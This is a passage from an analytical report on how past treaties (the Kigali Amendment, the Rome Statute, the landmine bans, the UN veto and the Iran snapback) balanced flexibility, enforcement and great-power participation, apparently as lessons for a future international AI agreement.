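Substitutes lowered the cost of the cuts, reduced the amount donors had to pay, and gave chemical firms a new product to sell. They also weakened the threat of trade bans in one respect, because a country that could no longer buy CFCs could buy the substitutes. The threat mattered most to countries like India that hoped to export CFCs, and it depended on the largest markets having already joined the treaty.

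### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment makes it possible to separate, roughly, the effect of trade bans from that of the other inducements. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment sets four timetables instead of the single delay used earlier. Each timetable sets limits as a share of a baseline that combines a country's HFC use with part of its use of an older group of chemicals.

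| Countries | First limit | Final limit | Years of HFC use in the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most developed countries | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 | 2011–2013 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 | 2011–2013 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 | 2020–2022 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 | 2024–2026 |

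The two later baselines are flawed because negotiators chose them in 2016, so for years afterward a country could get a higher limit by using more HFCs. India's group can do so until the end of 2026.

Very hot countries can get a further four-year delay. No country had made full use of it by the end of 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. Few governments have needed it yet, because most developing countries' limits began only in 2024, with a freeze.

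The amendment's ban on trade with outsiders takes effect much later than its other provisions. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), a notice to governments, states that the ban starts on 1 January 2033, provided that 70 parties have ratified. The rest of the amendment needed only 20 ratifications and took effect in 2019. Yet allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026. They did so at least six years before staying out would carry any penalty.

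So states can be brought into a treaty before its trade ban takes effect, at least when substitutes exist and a fund helps poorer members pay. The threat of a ban may still be necessary, because governments knew in 2016 that the ban was coming, and firms planning a factory look further ahead than 2033.

None of the 22 countries that have not joined is a major power. They include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Algeria and Jamaica, and several are at war or recovering from one. Iran, Iraq and Qatar belong to the group of ten countries with the most lenient timetable, so that group has been slower to join than the rest of the world. The leniency is unlikely to have deterred them, because negotiators gave the longest delays to the governments that were most reluctant to begin with. A simple comparison would therefore make a useful concession look harmful.

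The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. But the first targets were easy, and reported emissions of one gas, HFC-23, differ from the amount that scientists observe in the atmosphere. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

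Money remains the most contested term. Expert advisers estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reported during the negotiations. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new. The Secretariat calls this adequate. Under the London bargain, recipients that disagree can lawfully say that they cannot comply because the donors did not pay enough.

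## The Rome Statute and the great powers that stayed out

Every major power joined the Montreal Protocol, but the United States, China, Russia and India are not among the 125 parties to the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court, in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, since 2018, aggression. It can imprison people for life and recognises no immunity for heads of state, so a government that joins accepts that its own leaders could be imprisoned.

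### The prosecutor and the nationals of outsiders

Most of the objections to the Rome Statute concerned two articles. Article 15 lets the prosecutor open an investigation without a request from any state, although a panel of judges must approve it. Article 12 gives the court jurisdiction over crimes on a member's territory, whoever commits them. The court can therefore try an American soldier for a war crime committed in a member state, even though the United States never joined.

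Dutton's *Explaining State Commitment to the International Criminal Court* describes a much milder draft from 1994, in which ratification gave the court automatic jurisdiction only over genocide. The states concerned had to consent to jurisdiction over other crimes, and only states or the UN Security Council could start a case. Many major powers supported this approach, but most states at Rome wanted a stronger court.

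Critics argue that Article 12 overreaches because a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent. Supporters reply that it imposes no duties on non-member states, because any country may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil and members have passed that power to the court. The critics' best answer is that trying a soldier for carrying out official policy amounts to judging the government that made the policy.

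### The flexibility on offer

The International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (1998) bans reservations, so all of its flexibility is in the text. The table summarises its terms, including the 2010 amendments on aggression.

| Term | What it does | Who can use it | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority for national courts (Article 17) | Keeps a case out of the ICC while a state handles it | Any state with jurisdiction, including a non-party | ICC judges decide whether the national effort is genuine |
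| Deferral (Article 16) | Halts a case for 12 months, renewably | The Security Council | Needs nine of 15 votes and no veto |
| War crimes opt-out (Article 124) | Excludes war crimes by a state's nationals or on its territory | A state that is joining | Lasts seven years |
| Aggression opt-out (Article 15 *bis*) | Excludes aggression by the state that opts out | Any party | Does not apply if the Security Council refers the case |
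| Aggression exemption (Article 15 *bis*) | Excludes aggression by a non-party's nationals or on its territory | Every non-party, automatically | Does not apply if the Security Council refers the case |

According to *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010), France insisted on the war crimes opt-out during the negotiations. Only France and Colombia ever used it, and France gave it up in 2008, before it expired. The opt-out may have helped bring in a permanent member of the Security Council with troops abroad, with very little harm to the court. Kenya and Guatemala have used the separate opt-out for the crime of aggression.

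The United States used Article 16 without joining the statute. In 2002 it threatened to end the UN peacekeeping mission in Bosnia, and the Security Council responded by protecting peacekeepers sent by non-party states from the court for a year. The Council renewed this protection once. In 2004, after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public, the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and dropped its request.

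### What the United States asked for at Rome

The American delegation wanted cases to begin only with a referral from a state or the Security Council. It also wanted to require the consent of the accused person's own state, except in cases the Council referred. With other permanent members of the Council, it suggested a ten-year opt-out covering crimes against humanity as well as war crimes.

On the last day of the Rome conference, the United States proposed exempting the official acts of non-parties unless their governments consented. Norway moved that the conference take no action on the proposal, and the motion passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The conference then adopted the treaty by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

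| State | Position in 1998 | Later steps | Main stated objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | Signed in 2000, then announced in 2002 that it would not ratify | Jurisdiction over non-party nationals, especially troops abroad; a prosecutor who answers to no government |
| China | Against | Never signed | Jurisdiction without state consent; the prosecutor's powers; coverage of civil wars and of crimes against humanity in peacetime |
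| India | Abstained | Never signed | The Security Council's power to refer and defer cases; no ban on using nuclear weapons; the omission of terrorism |
| Russia | In favour | Signed in 2000, then announced in 2016 that it would not ratify | A court that it called one-sided, inefficient and not truly independent |

Russia's announcement came within days of a report in which the prosecutor treated its presence in Crimea as an occupation.

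The United States objected to the court's power over non-members, which the opt-outs did not address because only members could use them. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, complained to the Senate that a state could join, opt out of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years and shield its soldiers, while a non-member's soldiers had no such protection. The priority given to national courts helped more, because American courts could investigate first. But ICC judges would make the final decision on whether those investigations were genuine.

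In 2010 members exempted non-parties from the court's jurisdiction over aggression. Extending the exemption to war crimes and crimes against humanity would have met the main American demand. But it would also have put a non-party's army outside the court's jurisdiction while it was fighting in a member state, and protection from such armies is one reason to join.

No single concession would have satisfied all four powers. The United States wanted the Security Council to have more control over cases, whereas India objected to the control the Council already had.

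### Who joins a court that can punish them

Simmons and Danner suggest that strong enforcement can attract some states. After a civil war, a government may want to promise that it will commit no more atrocities, but its opponents have little reason to believe it. Joining the Rome Statute exposes its leaders to prosecution, which makes the promise more credible. A country whose own courts and voters can hold leaders to account has less need for this outside commitment.

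They tested the idea with quarterly data on 189 countries from 1998 to 2007, about 100 of which ratified. They recorded whether each country had fought a civil war between 1990 and 1997, counting any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The table shows how quickly each group ratified compared with peaceful countries that had weak institutions. A figure of 2 means that a country that had not yet joined was twice as likely to do so in a given quarter.

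| Group | Institutions measured by democracy | Institutions measured by rule of law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful, strong institutions | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Recent civil war, weak institutions | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Recent civil war, strong institutions | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Peaceful, weak institutions | 1 | 1 |

The second row supports their theory. Ongoing civil wars had no such effect, which they took as evidence that governments were not just using the court against the rebels they were fighting. Yet Uganda referred its own civil war to the court, which issued warrants only for rebel commanders. A government that expected this would have thought joining less risky than the treaty's text suggests.

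One of the control variables in the model is also doubtful. Countries whose nationals later won posts at the court ratified almost three times as fast, and Simmons and Danner treat this as a sign that those countries expected influence. But only nationals of member states can become judges, so part of the relationship follows from that rule.

Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, reached a different conclusion about violent autocracies. In their analysis, autocracies with weak courts and a history of violence tended to stay out, while peaceful democracies were the most likely to ratify. They described a "participation problem", in which the court needs active members but the states that fear its effectiveness have the most reason to stay away.

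Dutton also argues that states treat the court as a threat, and predicts that they will join only if they expect to comply. She objects that 25 deaths is a very low threshold for a civil war, since a widely used data set requires more than 1,000, and that a death count does not show whether the government committed any crimes. Her own study covers more than 190 countries from 1998 to 2008 and rates each government from 0 to 8 on torture, unlawful killings, political imprisonment and disappearances, which is closer to what a prosecutor would look for.

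The studies disagree about whether strong enforcement attracts or repels the governments it is most meant to restrain. But Simmons and Danner agree with Chapman and Chaudoin that the states most eager to join are peaceful democracies, which have the least to fear. The count of 125 members therefore overstates how many states will accept a real risk of punishment. Von Stein similarly argued that the IMF's Article VIII mostly selected countries that already meant to comply.

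Under either theory, a great power has little reason to join. In all seven versions of Simmons and Danner's model, countries with larger armed forces were slower to ratify.

Pressure from other states also affects whether countries join. Using monthly data from 1998 to 2004, Goodliffe and Hawkins found in *Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court* that countries' decisions to sign and ratify depended strongly on the states they relied on for trade, security and other resources. In Simmons and Danner's data, military allies of the European Union, whose members mostly supported the court, ratified 2.8 times as fast as other countries.

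### Withdrawals

A member can leave with a year's notice under Article 127, but the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before the exit. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both while the court was examining killings blamed on their governments. Withdrawing gave little protection to Rodrigo Duterte, who had taken the Philippines out as president. The Philippine authorities arrested him in 2025, and by September 2026 he was in The Hague awaiting trial, as Quell (2026) reports in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*.

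The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were withdrawing from the court, which they called a tool of neocolonial repression. They took months to begin the legal process, and the court confirmed in July 2026 that they had done so, according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). Nigeria Sun's *Niger hands in formal request to quit ICC* reports that Niger gave notice on 18 June 2026, so it remains bound until 18 June 2027.

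These exits fit poorly with the idea that governments join to limit what they can do later. All three juntas took power in coups, and a commitment meant to outlast the government that made it should restrain successors like these. They can leave with a year's notice, which is a weak restraint, although they remain answerable for anything they do before the year ends.

Hungary announced its withdrawal in 2025, but after an election brought in a new government, parliament voted to stay. Voters had time to change the outcome because withdrawal takes effect only after a notice period. Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026) treats the reversal as a chance for the European Union to strengthen its support for the court.

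Ukraine joined the Rome Statute in 2025, and Chad and Venezuela announced withdrawals in the summer of 2026. Quell reports that an American official asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and that Chad announced its withdrawal four days later. But Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026) reported in late September that only Naoero, the Pacific island state long known as Nauru, had answered President Trump's call to leave.

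### Sanctions from outside

The United States, the most powerful country outside the ICC, puts financial pressure on the court, whereas under the Montreal Protocol members put trade pressure on outsiders. Trump authorised sanctions on court officials in February 2025, after the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister over the war in Gaza. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump would never let the court prosecute Americans.

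A 180-day licence allows the transactions the court needs to keep operating. The State Department said the licence would give members time to show progress on American concerns. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls it a six-month ultimatum. The licence expires on 7 April 2027.

MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them. On 7 December the members unanimously approved terms for talks with Washington, according to van den Berg's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). The dispute is still about the court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-members, as it was in 1998.

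### Who carries out the arrests

The prosecutor can start a case without any government's agreement, so the procedure is fairly automatic at first. But the court has no police and relies on governments to arrest suspects, which gives them wide discretion over whether a suspect appears in court.

Members have a mixed record of arresting suspects. Dutton notes that Belgium arrested a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while Chad and Kenya hosted Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, despite a warrant for his arrest. South Africa and Jordan later hosted Bashir too. Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in 2024, and Hungary received Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025. Judges found South Africa, Jordan, Mongolia and Hungary in breach of their duty to arrest, but the most judges can do is refer a state to the members' assembly or, if the Security Council began the case, to the Council.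 Neither body penalised any of the four.

The Rome Statute imposes severe penalties on individuals but almost none on states that fail to cooperate. This may help explain why so many governments accepted it, because a leader who controls the police and avoids travel that risks arrest can expect to stay free while in office.

### Whether the court can work without the great powers

Supporters can point to trials that went ahead without the great powers. The court has convicted Congolese militia leaders and now holds Duterte. Its warrants can also restrict the travel of suspects it cannot catch. *Running the numbers on ICC deterrence*, an openDemocracy article in which researchers summarize their own study, reports that the court can deter the intentional killing of civilians under the right conditions. Simmons and Danner also associate ratification with tentative moves towards peace in violent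 countries with weak institutions.

Critics answer that the court treats weak countries more harshly than strong ones. Most of its early investigations were in Africa, though Quell notes that most of those began at the request of the countries concerned. Afghanistan provides clearer evidence of selectivity. In 2021 the prosecutor, citing limited resources, prioritised crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State over alleged crimes by American forces. Security Council referrals add to the imbalance, because the United States, China and Russia can vote to send other countries' cases to a court they have not joined themselves, and can veto referrals of their allies.

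Both sides are partly right, because the court works best against people who have lost power or never had much. It can try a militia leader even though the United States and China are not members, as long as some government is willing to make the arrest. An AI agreement would have to restrain governments and companies while they are still powerful, so it would depend much more on the great powers joining.

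## Two landmine treaties: a full ban without the great powers and weaker rules with them

The Rome Statute combines a deep commitment with severe penalties for individuals, so it is hard to tell which kept the great powers out. Two treaties on antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, make the causes easier to separate. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts these mines, while the Ottawa Convention (1997), also called the Mine Ban Treaty, bans them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined the protocol but not the Ottawa Convention.

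Neither treaty has strong enforcement, so fear of punishment cannot explain why the five powers refused the ban. They objected to the obligation to give up landmines. The two treaties are therefore useful evidence about how demanding a treaty's obligations can be before states refuse to join, but they show almost nothing about how much automatic enforcement states will accept.

| Term | Amended Protocol II | Ottawa Convention |
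| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties | No undetectable mines; mines delivered from a distance must self-destruct; other long-lasting mines only in fenced, marked and monitored fields | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer under any circumstances; destruction of stocks within four years and clearance of mined land within ten |
| Deferral | Up to nine years for older mines | None for the ban; extensions for clearance only |
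| Reservations | Possible under the Vienna Convention's default rules | None |
| Withdrawal | One year's notice, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends | Six months' notice with reasons, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends |
| Compliance procedure | Yearly reports and meetings; consultation between parties | Yearly reports; requests for clarification through the UN Secretary-General; fact-finding missions if members vote for them |
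| Parties | More than 100 | 162 |

The ban's compliance procedure is more elaborate, but it includes no penalty. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that Thailand used the procedure in July 2025, when it asked the Secretary-General to seek an explanation from Cambodia for new mines on their border. Cambodia, which denies laying them, replied in October. Greece and Ukraine missed their 2008 and 2010 deadlines for destroying stockpiles and still declare about 3.6 million mines between them.

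### Why the ban's supporters changed forums

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any party can block a change. Talks on stricter mine rules broke down in Vienna in 1995. Governments met again in Geneva in 1996 and agreed to rules the most reluctant of them would accept. China and other states with large stocks of older mines got the nine-year deferral. The United States, which already had many self-destructing mines, got rules that allowed such mines as long as no more than one in ten fails to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

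The protocol did improve on the original rules of 1980. Those covered only wars between states, while the new ones also covered civil wars.

By then some forty governments wanted a total ban, but a single objector in Geneva could have blocked it indefinitely. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban treaty. Governments that wanted a full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo, first had to endorse the goal of a ban. Two thirds of them could then adopt a text over the objections of the rest. A reluctant state could therefore do little more than stay out, whereas in Geneva it could have weakened the treaty for everyone. Downs and colleagues recommended a similar strategy of starting with committed states.

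### What the United States asked for at Oslo

The United States had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, another body that works by consensus. It joined the Oslo process only weeks before the final talks opened in September 1997, and asked for five changes:

- an exception for mines in Korea
- a delay, either by letting states defer some duties for nine years or by postponing the treaty until 60 states had joined, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and three quarters of past producers and users
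- a narrower definition that left out antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines to protect them
- a right to withdraw when its supreme interests were at stake
- stronger verification

One of these requests would have kept the treaty from taking effect until all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had joined. This went well beyond flexibility for the United States, because Russia or China could then have blocked the treaty indefinitely. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition based on the largest users of ozone-depleting chemicals, but those countries wanted that treaty.

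The delegates gave the United States an extra day to find support. It came back with a smaller package, withdrew it on 17 September for lack of backing, and did not sign the treaty that the conference adopted the next day. Opponents had argued that an exception for Korea would lead other states with dangerous borders to ask for their own. Later statements support that argument. ICBL-CMC reports that Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the United Nations in 2024 that they shared the ban's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their particular security needs.

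The refusal also made it easier for the United States to reverse course. In June 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024), the United States aligned its policy on using mines outside Korea with key provisions of the ban. It had voluntarily adopted roughly what membership with a Korea exception would have required, but a policy is easier to drop than a treaty. President Trump rescinded the policy in 2025, whereas a member would have had to give six months' notice and explain its reasons. Even with the exception, the Senate might not have approved the treaty, since that takes a two-thirds vote.

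### Mines made, sold and laid under the ban

Members of the Ottawa Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. As many as 40 of the roughly 50 states that once produced antipersonnel mines have stopped. The table gives ICBL-CMC's figures for the five powers, the year each joined the weaker treaty, and how each voted on the UN's annual resolution supporting the ban.

| State | Joined Amended Protocol II | UN vote in 2024 | Stockpile | Production in 2025 |
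| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1999 | Abstained | 3 million | None known |
| Russia | 2005 | Against | 26.5 million | Active |
| China | 1998 | In favour | Less than 5 million | None known, but not renounced |
| India | 1999 | Abstained | 4–5 million | Active |
| Pakistan | 1999 | Abstained | About 6 million | None known, but not renounced |

Open trade in these mines had almost disappeared by the mid-1990s. From 1999 until late 2024, ICBL-CMC did not conclusively document any transfers between states. The United States then announced two shipments to Ukraine, which belongs to the ban treaty and had asked for the mines.

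Russia has laid at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used mines every year since monitoring began in 1999. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the monitoring survey also found new use by Ukraine, Iran and North Korea, and by armed groups in twelve other countries.

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 the year before. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of this toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But casualties are a poor measure of whether members keep the ban. Half of the 2025 total came from Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined it. Many of Syria's victims were civilians returning after the war to land that was still contaminated. Improvised mines, which mostly come from armed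 groups that cannot join either treaty, were the largest single cause of casualties in 2024.

Work continues on the treaty's other main duty, clearing mines. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

### Whether the ban changed the conduct of outsiders

Supporters of the ban claim that the stigma it created restrains even states that never joined. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped production without joining, and at least nine non-members formally suspended exports. American forces have not used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. ICBL-CMC estimates that non-members' stockpiles have shrunk from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps fewer than 50 million.

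The last figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a revision to China's total could account for about 105 million of the 110 million decline. ICBL-CMC once estimated that China had 110 million mines, but in 2014 China told the researchers that it had fewer than five million. They are unsure how it counted them. China has destroyed some old mines, but nobody outside its government knows how many.

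The record on exports is more impressive, but restraint began before the ban. The United States suspended exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty was negotiated in Oslo. The campaign that led to the treaty was already changing governments' policies, so it accounts for some of the restraint. Amended Protocol II, which binds all five powers, also restricts transfers.

Armies may also have had military reasons to want fewer mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that other weapons could be at least as effective. If many generals agreed, states outside the ban gave up little by holding back. The war in Ukraine has since raised demand for mines, and restraint has weakened among both members and non-members.

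The stigma against landmines has had some influence on American policy, but a limited one. Obama restricted the use of mines outside Korea in 2014, and Trump cancelled the policy in 2020 because, the White House said, it could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. Biden restored most of it in 2022. A December 2025 memo (Department of War, 2025) removed the geographic limits again and let regional commanders approve the use of mines. The policy would probably depend less on who won the last election if the stigma were as strong as supporters believe.

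The same memo kept every American duty under Amended Protocol II. It also requires all activated mines, including those laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days, which is stricter than the protocol. The United States thus kept its commitments under the weaker treaty when it ended its voluntary alignment with the stronger one. But the protocol asked for little that American forces were not already doing, which is the pattern Downs and colleagues would predict.

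The ban has probably made exporting mines more embarrassing for governments that care what their allies think. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern about the American mine shipments to Ukraine. There is little sign that the ban restrained Russia or Myanmar.

### Five withdrawals and an attempted suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the ban treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced its own plans to leave two weeks later.

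| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five had joined years after the treaty took effect in 1999. Starting with committed states can therefore bring in reluctant ones later without making them as committed as the founders.

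Military need does not fully explain the decisions to leave. Finland's prime minister said the country was "not currently facing an immediate military threat". Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving in January 2024, and Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that defending the country did not require it. The governments may have reassessed the danger or wanted to send Russia a signal. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since indicated that they will produce mines.

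Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was at war. Instead, on 18 July 2025, it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the war ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. It argued that it had joined the ban because of security assurances that Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave it in 1994, and that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances.

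ICBL-CMC overstates Article 73 of the Vienna Convention when it replies that the article rules out this argument during an armed conflict. The article leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. A better objection is that an invasion is hard to describe as unforeseen, because the drafters of the mine ban prohibited mines under any circumstances and barred states from leaving in the middle of a conflict. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged the other members to reject the suspension. Meanwhile, social media posts suggest that Ukrainian groups are using 3D printers to make antipersonnel mines for drones to drop.

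### Would an escape clause have kept them in?

The rule against leaving during a war may have hastened the five withdrawals, because a government that expects an invasion and thinks it might want mines has to leave while it is still at peace. An escape clause for states under armed attack would have removed that reason to leave early. It would also have given Ukraine a lawful way to do what it tried to do, while requiring it to return to the ban afterwards.

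But a right to lay mines after an attack is of little use to an army that has no mines. The five states wanted to make mines, store them and train soldiers to use them before any attack. A clause that allowed all of this in peacetime would suspend most of the treaty for any state with a threatening neighbour. India, Pakistan and both Koreas could claim to qualify. The parties to the Montreal Protocol dealt with doubtful claims by having experts review each exemption, but no government would wait for such a review during an invasion.

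Mines also outlast the emergency and can injure people for decades. A state could promise to clear its mines after the war, but it might lose the territory or lack the money. A ban on a weapon of war also accomplishes little if it lapses during a war.

Drafters could have tried a narrower clause that let a state under attack use only self-destructing mines and required it to record where it laid them. All five departing states are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so roughly similar rules already bind them. An escape clause would mainly have added an obligation to return to the ban. That might have been useful for Ukraine, which says it wants only a pause. The clause would probably have done less to keep the five departing states in the treaty, and it would have weakened the ban for the 162 states that remain.

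## What major powers accepted in trade, security and inspection treaties

Neither landmine treaty had a penalty that a major power needed to fear. Other treaties have exposed major powers to trade retaliation, surprise inspections or deductions from their future emission allowances. Major powers usually accepted such terms only if they could still block the penalty or leave the treaty.

### The veto as the price of joining the United Nations

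The UN Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions on a country, and it can authorise war. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision.

James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, traces the veto back to the League of Nations, where every member had one because almost all decisions required unanimity. The US Senate still refused to join. Critics objected above all to Article X, which committed members to defend one another's territory, because they thought it would draw the country into wars without a decision by Congress. Thirty-five of the 49 Republican senators were willing to join if a statement made clear that Congress could require the United States to withdraw. President Wilson refused to consider it, and the treaty failed. A clearer exit might have overcome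 the senators' main objection, which was that the commitment was automatic.

The governments that planned the UN during the Second World War agreed early on that the great powers would have a veto, but they disagreed about whether a power could use it in its own disputes. American, British and Chinese officials thought a power should have to abstain in such cases. The Soviet Union, which the League had expelled for attacking Finland, refused. James points out that abstaining would have been easier for the United States and Britain, which expected to have many friends on the Council, than for the Soviet Union, which expected none. But in January 1945 Roosevelt also worried about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the United States could not vote.

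At Yalta the next month, the three leaders agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully, but could still vote on sanctions and the use of force. A great power therefore gave up its veto over the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, where the Council could do it little harm, and kept its veto over enforcement.

James argues that the number of vetoes and their exact scope could easily have been different. But he cites the jurist Richard Goldstone's view that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would certainly not have joined the United Nations without a veto. Smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference in 1945, but they had little leverage. According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, the Charter could take effect only after all five permanent members had ratified it.

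The UN Charter has no exit clause. A permanent member of the Security Council hardly needs one, because it can veto any sanctions against itself and any amendment that would remove its veto. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. Russia vetoed the resolution against its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### An automatic penalty for Iran

The permanent members have been more willing to accept automatic penalties for other countries. In 2015 they, Germany and the European Union made a deal with Iran, which agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. During the talks, Washington wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions without risking a veto, The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto*. Russia's UN ambassador said "there can be no automaticity, none whatsoever", according to The Algemeiner's *Russia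 Rejects Immediate Sanctions ‘Snap-Back’ Should Iran Break Nuclear Deal*. Two months later Russia voted for an almost entirely automatic mechanism, known as the snapback.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets out the steps:

1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council that it believes another party has seriously failed to perform.
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one in the first ten days, the Council's president must do so.
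3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

One permanent member can normally veto sanctions in the Council, but under the snapback, one permanent member could restore them by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, report that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, warned that others could use the precedent against the United States. Sievers and Daws reply that all five permanent members had to accept the snapback and would have to accept any future version.

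Iran got some protection in return. The mechanism would expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that complied with the deal. Iran also put on record that it would stop meeting its commitments if the sanctions came back. But it had no comparable way to punish the other parties. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions even though Iran was complying. Iran could respond only by exceeding the deal's limits, which it began to do in 2019.

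Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has said that Iran accepted the snapback because it was sure it would never break the deal (Iran Watch, *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov’s remarks and answers to media questions*, 2025). But Iran International reported that Iran's negotiator, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the snapback replaced a much worse plan from Russia and France. Both men had reason to shift the blame by then, because the sanctions had just returned.

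### How the snapback worked in 2025

The United States had tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The Council's president refused to act because the United States was no longer a participant. A state that leaves a treaty may therefore lose the power to enforce it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, five short of the nine it needed (Mishra, 2025), so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months, according to UN News' *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025), and the sanctions returned that weekend.

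Russia and China do not accept that this happened. In a joint letter with Iran (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*), they argued that the three European states had no right to use the snapback because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. On this view, the whole resolution expired on 18 October and the sanctions ended for good.

Their refusal matters because the Council still needs their cooperation to run the sanctions. A committee that works by consensus maintains the list of targets and supervises a panel of experts who look for violations. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia and China opposed updates to the list and rejected the proposed experts, while the wider dispute left the committee without a chair. The other members could still meet about Iran because procedural votes cannot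 be vetoed. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel, whose members had never been approved, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

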